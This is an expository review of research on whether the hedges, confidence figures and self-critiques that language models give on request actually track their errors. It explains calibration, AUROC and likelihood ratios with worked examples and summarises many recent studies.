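# Whether an AI model's requested self-doubt tracks its errors

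## What requested self-doubt would have to show to count as evidence

Requested self-doubt is any hedge, confidence figure, self-critique or list of possible errors that an AI model gives because someone asked for it. The models here are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, so a user who cannot check an answer may ask the model how sure it is or what might be wrong. Many users then treat the reply as information about the answer. The reply is sometimes informative, but testing whether it is requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, some counting, and a few definitions.

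In a typical exchange, a student gives a model a multiple-choice problem, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model picks option A, π²/4 − 2. The student can't do the integral and asks for three reasons the answer could be wrong. The model lists three possible errors: misapplying the symmetry trick that removes the exponential, making a sign error in the integration by parts (which would give option B), and forgetting the factor of one half that the symmetry brings in. The answer now seems to have survived an inspection, so the student trusts it more and copies it down.

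The student is invented, but the problem and the reasons are real. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took the problem from an Indian engineering entrance exam, had one model (DeepSeek R1) answer it, and had another (DeepSeek V3) write reasons for and against the answer. Option A is correct. The instructions to V3 contained the question and the answer but no working, so V3 had no working to check, and each reason describes a mistake that somebody could make on a problem of this type. If R1 had picked B, the warning about the sign error would have been just as plausible with the letters swapped.

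It is less clear whether real users react like the student. In the same study, high-school graduates judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, on problems that most of them could not solve. Those shown only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. Those who also read an explanation arguing only that the answer was correct accepted 58.0% and 74.0%. Those given reasons on both sides accepted 46.9% and 67.7%, which is the same overall rate as with the answer alone, 57.3%. This is evidence against any blanket claim that lists of doubts falsely reassure people, but it is weak. With 25 people per group, the drop of about seven percentage points on wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Also, nobody in the study read only reasons against an answer, or reasons from the model that had given it.

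### Treatment and test

The student's request could serve as a treatment that leads to a better answer, or as a test of whether the existing answer is wrong.

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) gives an example of how asking a model to doubt itself can help. Hills asked ChatGPT-4o about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options choose less often or end up less satisfied. The first answer explained the effect, its causes and the evidence for it, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that had put the average effect at roughly zero. Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", and the next answer included the controversy over the effect. The prompt draws on research on human judgement, where asking people to consider why they might be wrong before judging again works better than simply asking them twice. Asking a model this question is a sensible way to look for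 evidence it omitted.

As a test, the same demonstrations leave the matter open. Every case that Hills presents starts from an answer with a known fault: a stereotyped pairing of names with words, a confident choice about a disorder of an organ that does not exist, the one-sided summary of the choice literature. Hills ran each more than ten times and got the same kind of reply each time. But no case starts from a good answer. If "Yes, I could be wrong" also follows correct answers, then the "yes" tells the user nothing, however useful the paragraphs after it may be. (Hills was arguing for a way to reduce bias and did not set out to build an error detector.)

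Requested self-doubt can improve a model's answers without showing which ones were wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, then criticises and revises every answer, fixing 12 of the wrong ones and spoiling 3 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, so the self-doubt works as a treatment. But the critiques may have found fault with all 100 answers in much the same tone, and a user who read only those critiques could not have picked out the wrong answers. Conversely, a confidence figure might separate right answers from wrong ones very well but leave every answer unchanged. The two claims therefore need different experiments. To evaluate self-doubt as a treatment, researchers can compare the answers before and after the request, without recording the doubt. To evaluate it as a test, they need to compare the doubt that follows wrong first answers with the doubt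 that follows right ones.

### Displayed, intrinsic and calibrated uncertainty

Asking a model for doubt changes the wording of its answer, which is only one of the things people mean by a model's uncertainty. *Displayed uncertainty* is the doubt a reader finds in that wording. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is uncertainty within the model itself, which researchers estimate from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces of text, or from how much its answers vary when they repeat the question. *Calibrated uncertainty* is stated confidence that matches the share of answers that are correct, so four in five of the answers a model marks "80%" are correct.

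Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned displayed and intrinsic uncertainty into numbers between 0 and 1. For the display, they take the probability that a reader would give the claim going by the wording alone. For the intrinsic side, they put the same question to the model 20 more times and count contradictions:

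intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ answers sampled)

If the original answer gives 1961 as Barack Obama's birth year, then "August 4, 1961" agrees with it and "1962" contradicts it. If 8 of 20 other answers contradict it, the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.6. A reader might infer a confidence of 0.95 from the unhedged statement "Obama was born in 1961", which is 0.35 higher than the intrinsic confidence. *Faithful calibration* means that this gap is small for each claim, whether or not the claim is true.

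The uncertainty a model displays routinely differs from its intrinsic uncertainty. In the 2024 experiments, none of the five models hedged under a plain question-and-answer prompt, although their repeated answers often conflicted. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. They found that raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the signals they took from the models' behaviour and internal states (0 means no relation, 1 an identical ordering). Displayed doubt can also change for purely social reasons. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different role-play settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words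 or in numbers, or not at all. When cast as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms.

Intrinsic and calibrated uncertainty differ when a model has learned something false. If it gives the same wrong date in all twenty repeats, its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 and its accuracy is zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such cases "honest mistakes" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Hedging that perfectly matched the model's intrinsic uncertainty would not flag any of these mistakes, and the three researchers think only more knowledge helps.

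The uncertainty a model displays may not match how often it is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles to identify. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

Even a faithful hedge means only that the model might answer differently next time. It is evidence of error only to the extent that unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones. They usually are, but how much more often has to be measured.

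### Why calibration is not enough

The commonest measure in this literature is expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with 0 as perfect. One groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

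In the earlier example of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the model might have attached 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 48 were right (80%), and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 22 were right (55%). Its confidence would then exceed its accuracy by 10 and 5 percentage points, and ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

*Discrimination* is a separate property that describes how well a signal distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives a simple method, which pairs every right answer with every wrong one, counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and gives ties half credit. Here there are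 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 and ties in 972, so AUROC is (864 + 486) ÷ 2,100, or 0.64.

A second model could also be right 70% of the time but give "70%" as its confidence in every answer. All its answers would fall into a single group whose average confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE would be exactly 0. Every pair would be a tie, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. This model has a better ECE than the earlier one, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, while the earlier model's scores help somewhat.

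Yona and colleagues use the same construction, with 60% in place of 70%, and add that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal". *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same degenerate case and reports both measures together. The case matters in practice because several real models come close to it.

Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Stated confidence, taken from a five-step verbal scale and rescaled to fit, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), meaning that the groups it formed differed much more in actual accuracy. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model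 and task it never rose above 50%. These are small models from a single family, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones, but a model of any size can get a low ECE this way.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an even starker case in models that read images. On clean images, stated and internal confidence looked the same in a reliability diagram, the standard plot of confidence against accuracy. But on the same predictions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 for spotting errors, which is about chance, while internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92. The model was nearly always right and nearly always confident, so both signals matched its average accuracy, but only internal confidence distinguished its errors from its correct answers.

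Another reason to give good calibration little weight is that it is easy to repair after the fact. Anyone with a batch of marked answers can relabel the scale, so that "95%" becomes "70%" if 70% of such answers turn out right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this for the stated confidence of four models and reduced ECE from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, which relabelling does not change, so discrimination remained weak, between 0.53 and 0.60. Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an established method that rewards calibration, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve.

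How much discrimination is enough depends on how the user will use it. Yona and colleagues surveyed published AUROCs for factual questions, covering many ways of extracting confidence, and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its most doubtful answers until only 5% of the rest were errors also removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. The surveyed figures come largely from models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may do better, but an AUROC described as good, such as 0.75, can still mean losing many correct answers.

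### What a single doubt is worth

AUROC describes a signal over a whole batch. The student has one answer and one reply, and needs to know what to make of them. For that it helps to reduce the reply to a yes-or-no flag (did it raise a serious doubt?) and count how the flags fall:

hit rate = wrong answers with a flag ÷ all wrong answers

false-alarm rate = right answers with a flag ÷ all right answers

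likelihood ratio = hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The likelihood ratio is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the odds do not change, and the flag is no evidence of whether the answer is wrong.

Take the 100 answers with 30 errors once more, and a model that lists caveats every time. It flags all 30 wrong answers, which sounds excellent, and also all 70 right ones. Both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1, and an answer with caveats is wrong 30% of the time, exactly as it was before anyone asked. Compare a model that raises a serious doubt on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones:

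| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious doubt | 18 | 14 | 32 | 56% |
| No serious doubt | 12 | 56 | 68 | 18% |
| All answers | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |

The second model's ratio is 3, which raises the odds of an error from 30:70 to 90:70, the 56% in the table. The absence of serious doubt is also evidence, since answers that draw none are wrong 18% of the time, compared with 30% of all answers. Asking the second model is plainly worthwhile, even though it misses 12 errors and nearly half of its serious doubts are about correct answers.

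The ratio ignores how often the flag appears. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), unprompted hedging has a ratio of about 2.2 but separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly (an AUROC of 0.56), because three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a flag that rarely appears cannot score well. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.70.

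The other caution is that the chance a doubted answer is wrong also depends on the model's starting error rate. Consider a model that is wrong only 5% of the time but doubts its wrong and right answers at the same rates as before, a ratio of 3. Among 100 answers, it flags 3 of the 5 wrong ones and 19 of the 95 right ones, so a doubted answer is wrong 3 times in 22, or about 14%, and a user who abandons every doubted answer will mostly abandon correct ones. The more accurate the model, the larger the share of its doubts that fall on correct answers, even if its discrimination is no worse.

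All of this requires a flag that can be absent, and the four main ways of asking for self-doubt differ in whether they provide one. A user can ask for hedges, so that the model marks uncertain claims in ordinary words, and the flag is the presence or strength of the hedge. A user can ask for a confidence figure, which ranks the answers directly and needs no interpretation. A user can ask the model to critique its own earlier answer, which gives a clear flag if the user also asks for a verdict; otherwise somebody has to decide which criticisms are serious. And a user can ask, as the student did, for reasons the answer could be wrong. Because that question presupposes that there are some, a model that complies will list reasons for every answer it gives. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 100%, and any evidence in the reply has to come from the content of the reasons.

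## Asking for hedges in ordinary words

The mildest way to request self-doubt is to ask the model to use words such as "probably", "I think" or "possibly" where it is unsure of its answer. The reply still reads like an ordinary answer, and the doubt appears next to the claim it concerns. Most measures of discrimination and calibration need a number, so the hedges have to be converted to numbers before those measures can be applied.

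### Turning a hedge into a number

The oldest method is to ask people what the words mean to them. Much of this research relies on a survey in which more than 120 people gave a probability for each of 18 phrases, such as "almost certain", "probably" and "about even". Models use far more than 18 phrases, so researchers often use a second model as a judge. They show it a few scored examples and have it rate how decisive each claim is, from 0 (no commitment) to 1 (complete commitment).

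Judges vary widely in how closely their scores match human ratings. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) put surveyed phrases into 300 short answers and compared the judges' scores with the human averages. Its own scoring prompt reached a correlation of 0.67. The scoring setup from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues, which started this line of work, reached 0.21. That is a good reason to keep the 2024 paper's definitions but no longer rely on its numbers.

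Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, again used human raters, but on a larger scale. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, and paid five people to rate each of 10,000 such sentences from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 judging prompt. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because the team kept only ratings close to the average for each level, about a quarter of the total, for both training and testing. Real readers disagree much more than the filtered ratings do. The team gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably rate at 30% and another at 70%.

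### Measuring faithful calibration

With a number for the wording, one can compare it with the model's intrinsic confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree with the claim. Yona and colleagues defined the faithfulness of an answer as

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × sum over the N claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Liu and colleagues illustrate the definition with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two claims. Suppose the first has a decisiveness of 1 and the model never contradicts it, so its gap is 0. Suppose readers give the second claim a decisiveness of 0.4 because of "possibly", and 12 of 20 repeated answers agree on 1961, for an intrinsic confidence of 0.6. Its gap is 0.2, so the average gap is 0.1 and the sentence scores 0.9. Without "possibly", the second gap would be 0.35, as in the earlier example, and the score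 would fall to about 0.83.

To score a model on a whole set of questions, researchers sort its answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands with equal weight. The equal weighting prevents a model whose intrinsic confidence is usually high from scoring well just by never hedging. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

A model can score well on this measure with hedges that carry no information. Suppose it attaches the same hedge, worth 0.5, to every answer. Its gap is 0.5 at the extremes of intrinsic confidence, 0 in the middle and 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75. That is far better than the blunt model, even though hedges that never vary tell the reader nothing about which answers to doubt. In the results below, a rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 can therefore come from hedging in the right places or from hedging everywhere.

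### Hedges nobody asked for

Measuring what a request for hedges adds requires knowing how well hedges track errors without one. The fullest recent measurement of this is the November 2026 study by Sadi and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model received 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention doubt, so any hedging was the models' default behaviour.

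The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives the likelihood ratio of about 2.2 mentioned earlier. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges were informative. But the AUROC was only 0.56, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The incomplete questions are the harder test, because a model that names a tribe without knowing which chief is meant has to guess. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% on complete questions, a difference that could be chance. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled, from 8.2% to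 16.4%. The likelihood ratio therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 1.7, which means the hedges were less informative when the models had to guess. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated which subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

These figures depend on human labels that had to be corrected. Two of the researchers scored the answers and agreed closely on which were correct, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Counting a reply like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as an error could make hedging look like a better sign of error than it is. An AI-assisted audit moved 247 such replies and refusals into a separate category. On hedging, the raters at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They reread the definitions, scored the hedging again and then agreed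 completely, though this doesn't show that the rule they settled on is the right one. Their middle category, "qualified", covered both plain statements and weak hedges such as "likely", so a reader who counted those as hedges would find fewer unhedged errors.

Hedging language predicted errors even less well in a study of a specialist field. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging, many of them about operating one manufacturer's scanners. Without multiple-choice options, the models answered between 37% and 61% correctly, so there were many errors to predict. Across 5,460 free-text responses, hedging language predicted these errors with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

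Radau concludes that users can't pick out the wrong answers by their wording. That seems right for this default style of answer, but the analysis is a single paragraph and doesn't report how often the models hedged. An AUC of 0.50 could mean that they hardly ever hedged, or that they hedged often but no more on wrong answers than on right ones. Asking for hedges might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

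### What the request adds

Tao and colleagues tested directly whether requested hedges track correctness. They asked a range of models factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and used their small model to score the wording of the answers. The table gives AUROCs for ten models on SimpleQA, a set of short, hard questions of which GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right.

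| Model | Plain question | Asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

All ten improved, and the average rose from 0.56 to about 0.68. This is the best evidence in favour of asking. For Claude Sonnet 4, the instruction turned a weak signal into a useful one, comparable to methods that sample many answers and measure how much they disagree. For GPT-5 it did almost nothing, even though two smaller models from the same family were among the best in the table. A user can't infer from a model's general ability, or from its maker, whether its requested hedges will be any good. (All ten models are also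 well behind the current ones, so the ranking itself is of little use now.)

In computing these scores, Tao and colleagues treated a refusal to answer as an answer with zero confidence, so a model gets credit for declining questions that it would have got wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models declining more often, which is useful but is not hedging. The wording also stayed too confident. Leaving refusals aside, the expected calibration error under the hedging instruction was above 0.3 for eight of the ten models.

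Liu and colleagues tested whether asking a model to express uncertainty makes its wording more faithful to its intrinsic confidence, which is different from its correctness. They tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without a request, average faithfulness ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about what a model gets by never hedging. They then tried four short instructions to express uncertainty and kept whichever worked best for each model and dataset. Even with that advantage, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. GPT-4o mini went from 0.45 to 0.52. No one wording was consistently best, so there seems to be little point in working hard on the phrasing of a plain request. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, personas and promised rewards, added at most 0.08 on average for any model.

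Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method meant to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. When Liu and colleagues combined it with a plain hedging request, faithfulness fell in all 16 tests, from a range of 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

*Metacognitive* prompts, which concern the model's awareness of its own thinking, helped most. The strongest version described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, faithfulness rose from 0.57 under the plain request to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.60 to about 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 0.53 to about 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

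Liu and colleagues removed everything about self-awareness from the prompt but kept the hedging language, and GPT-4o mini still reached a faithfulness score of 0.68 to 0.69. Roughly two thirds of its improvement therefore came from being shown how to hedge, which makes it less certain that the full prompt gave the models access to doubts they had not been expressing. The best scores in the experiment are also no higher than the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally. This doesn't show that the models did so, but the faithfulness score alone can't rule it out.

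### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

A model might use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If "perhaps" always accompanied claims on which the model's repeated answers agreed 80% of the time, a user could learn what it meant. Two members of the MetaFaith team tested this possibility in May 2026 in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026). They told 13 models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when unsure. They defined a phrase's meaning for each model as the model's average intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it. They repeated this on 11 datasets to see whether the meanings stayed the same.

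Within one dataset, a phrase's average intrinsic confidence predicted that of new sentences fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one dataset to another, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed (0.11 to 0.13). For many of the models, the confidence a phrase stood for also rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so "likely" tended to mean less confidence on harder datasets.

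The phrases also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the spread between them was typically 8% to 29% of their average, so if the average phrase stood for a confidence of 0.7, most of the others would be fairly close to that. A reader may therefore see a larger difference between "probably" and "possibly" than the model's usage supports.

If one of a model's phrases went with higher confidence than another on one dataset, it tended to do so on others, and for most models the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't change for Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. This suggests giving much more weight to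 whether a claim has a hedge than to which hedge it is.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four of the models. The spread between phrases shrank for all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the prompt that makes hedging look more faithful to a human reader seems to make different hedges correspond to more similar levels of the model's own confidence. This would be expected if part of the gain in *MetaFaith* came from more hedging overall, but the two studies used different models and datasets, and neither tested that explanation directly.

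### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gani, Meskin and colleagues measured whether such language follows the model's intrinsic confidence. They scored the working step by step, using a judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings on short texts. They estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways: from the model's token probabilities, from its internal states, and from whether it wrote a similar step when they restarted it from the same point.

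The most telling comparison involves pairs of models that share a starting point, one of them with extra training on two million worked solutions in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. Its intrinsic confidence did not fall with it: the estimate from internal states went from 0.84 to 0.89, and the one from token probabilities from 0.74 to 0.79. Faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53 on the first estimate and from 0.80 to 0.60 on the second. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was less clear-cut. Its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while the estimate from internal states barely moved (0.91 to 0.93) and the one from token probabilities slipped from 0.91 to 0.82. Both models had become far more hesitant in style than any change in their confidence would justify. (How training produces this is a subject for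 a later section.)

The reasoning also did not sound much more doubtful where the answers were worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.67 on a set of legal tasks, where it got 76% right, and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where it got 6% right.

Gani and colleagues then added requests for faithful hedging, including the metacognitive prompt that had done best in *MetaFaith*. Accuracy improved, most clearly with that prompt, but average faithfulness stayed about the same on all three estimates, so the requests did not make the expressed doubt more informative.

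How large the mismatch looks depends on how one defines intrinsic confidence. Across whole pieces of working, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated sampling. The token-based correlation may be higher because that estimate follows the local wording of the text, which the judge also scores. These results concern the working, whereas users mostly rely on the final answer. Tao and colleagues looked at final answers and found that GPT-5's hedges were substantially better when it could reason for about 1,000 tokens than when it couldn't reason at all. Reasoning may therefore improve the hedge on the answer even if hesitations in the working mean little.

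### Adding and removing the hedges

If hedges carried most of the available evidence about errors, deleting them should make errors harder to detect. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pinocchio* on a model they had trained to predict whether another model's answer is correct. It learned from about 32,000 graded responses by seven models and sees only the question, the response and some labels, such as which model wrote the response. On new questions its AUROC was 0.863, well above most of the figures for hedging in this section, though those figures come from different questions.

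Stripping words such as "maybe" and "I think" from every response left the AUROC at 0.864. Inserting hedges lowered it to 0.857 and reduced the average predicted chance of being correct by about 0.06. These figures come from the paper's appendix; the main text gives slightly larger changes, but they are also small. Blanking out the question lowered the AUROC by about 0.06, to 0.805, so most of the signal was available from the response alone, and almost none of it depended on the hedges.

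The test shows that a good error detector can work without hedges, but not that hedges are uninformative. If the responses contained few hedges, as default answers often do, there was little to remove. A hedge may also duplicate another signal in the response, such as vague detail, that the detector can use but a hurried user cannot. Still, the result counts against relying on tone. Inserting hedges makes an answer sound less certain without changing whether it is correct. Hayes and colleagues also report that their detector did worst on the most difficult benchmarks, where even correct responses contain hedges.

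## Asking for a confidence figure

A confidence figure is the easiest kind of requested self-doubt to evaluate because it is already a number. The user can ask for it with the answer, in a second reply, after every step of a worked solution, or in a fresh conversation that shows the model the question and answer again. This choice can change the figure considerably. Most research on confidence figures measures calibration rather than discrimination.

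### The early results

The first success came from training a model to give confidence figures. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with its accuracy on that type of question. GPT-3 then gave figures for new kinds of question, such as naming a prime number below 208. They scored these figures with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so 0 is perfect. The trained figures scored 0.220, against 0.374 for GPT-3's token probabilities and 0.341 for giving the same figure every time. On multiplication and division, the trained figures only matched the constant figure, and the token probabilities scored better than both.

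A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got useful confidence figures from chat models without any such training. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for confidence estimated from how often the same answer came up in ten samples. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses with a probability for each and keeping the most likely one cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065 and GPT-4's from 0.201 to 0.056.

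The extra guesses helped much less with ranking the answers. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining answers are as one discards the least confident ones. On the same science questions, this score rose from 0.744 to 0.763 for ChatGPT and fell from 0.843 to 0.815 for GPT-4. The score depends partly on overall accuracy, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC. Listing alternatives seems to have lowered the confidence figures to a more sensible level without making them much more useful for identifying errors.

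### What the figure reads out

A model generates a stated confidence of "80%" as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure need not match the probabilities the model assigned to that answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the figure may instead reflect patterns from training, the phrasing of the prompt, or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

The broadest test of whether models' stated confidence agrees with their internal probabilities covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer on eight multiple-choice tasks. They then compared the score with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The correlation across individual questions averaged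 only 0.135. It was 0.48 when they first averaged the scores for each combination of task, model and prompt, so a chart of averages makes the scores look far more informative about any one answer than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. In the trained versions, which are the kind people chat with, stated confidence had a slightly higher correlation with token probabilities (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be chance) but a clearly worse ECE (0.287 against 0.191). The low correlations show that the two measures aren't interchangeable, but they don't prove that stated confidence is bad at finding errors, because token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness.

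A model's stated confidence figure may contain information that the other signal lacks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the stated figure had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the other signal. Each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, but the stated figure was worse at predicting accuracy.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what the extra information is. In the experiment, a model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told what comes next. It then sees its answer again and chooses whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". For each confidence signal, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same questions, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting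 whether the model would commit to it.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B took this test without extended reasoning. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 to 0.80 for their token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for their stated figures. The stated figures predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 0.20. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

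Such a gap could have a simple explanation. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes some threshold, its confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts the truth, even if it is only a noisy estimate of the truth. To test this, Kumaran took ratings on a ten-step verbal scale, removed whatever the token probabilities could account for, and examined the remainder. The remainder still predicted commitment (a median AUROC of 0.64), though it should have been noise if the simple explanation were right. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

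This argument assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the evidence about correctness, which is plausible for these four models but less so for models that reason at length. In four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness. Even for reasoning models, though, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

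Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal activations just after the model answered, before it had seen the question about committing. The classifier predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

Kumaran then used steering to test whether the activations linked to verbal confidence affect abstention. Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. Kumaran removed the part this direction shared with a similar one for token probabilities, then added the rest to the activations while Gemma 4 was deciding whether to commit to an answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect,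 perhaps because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time.

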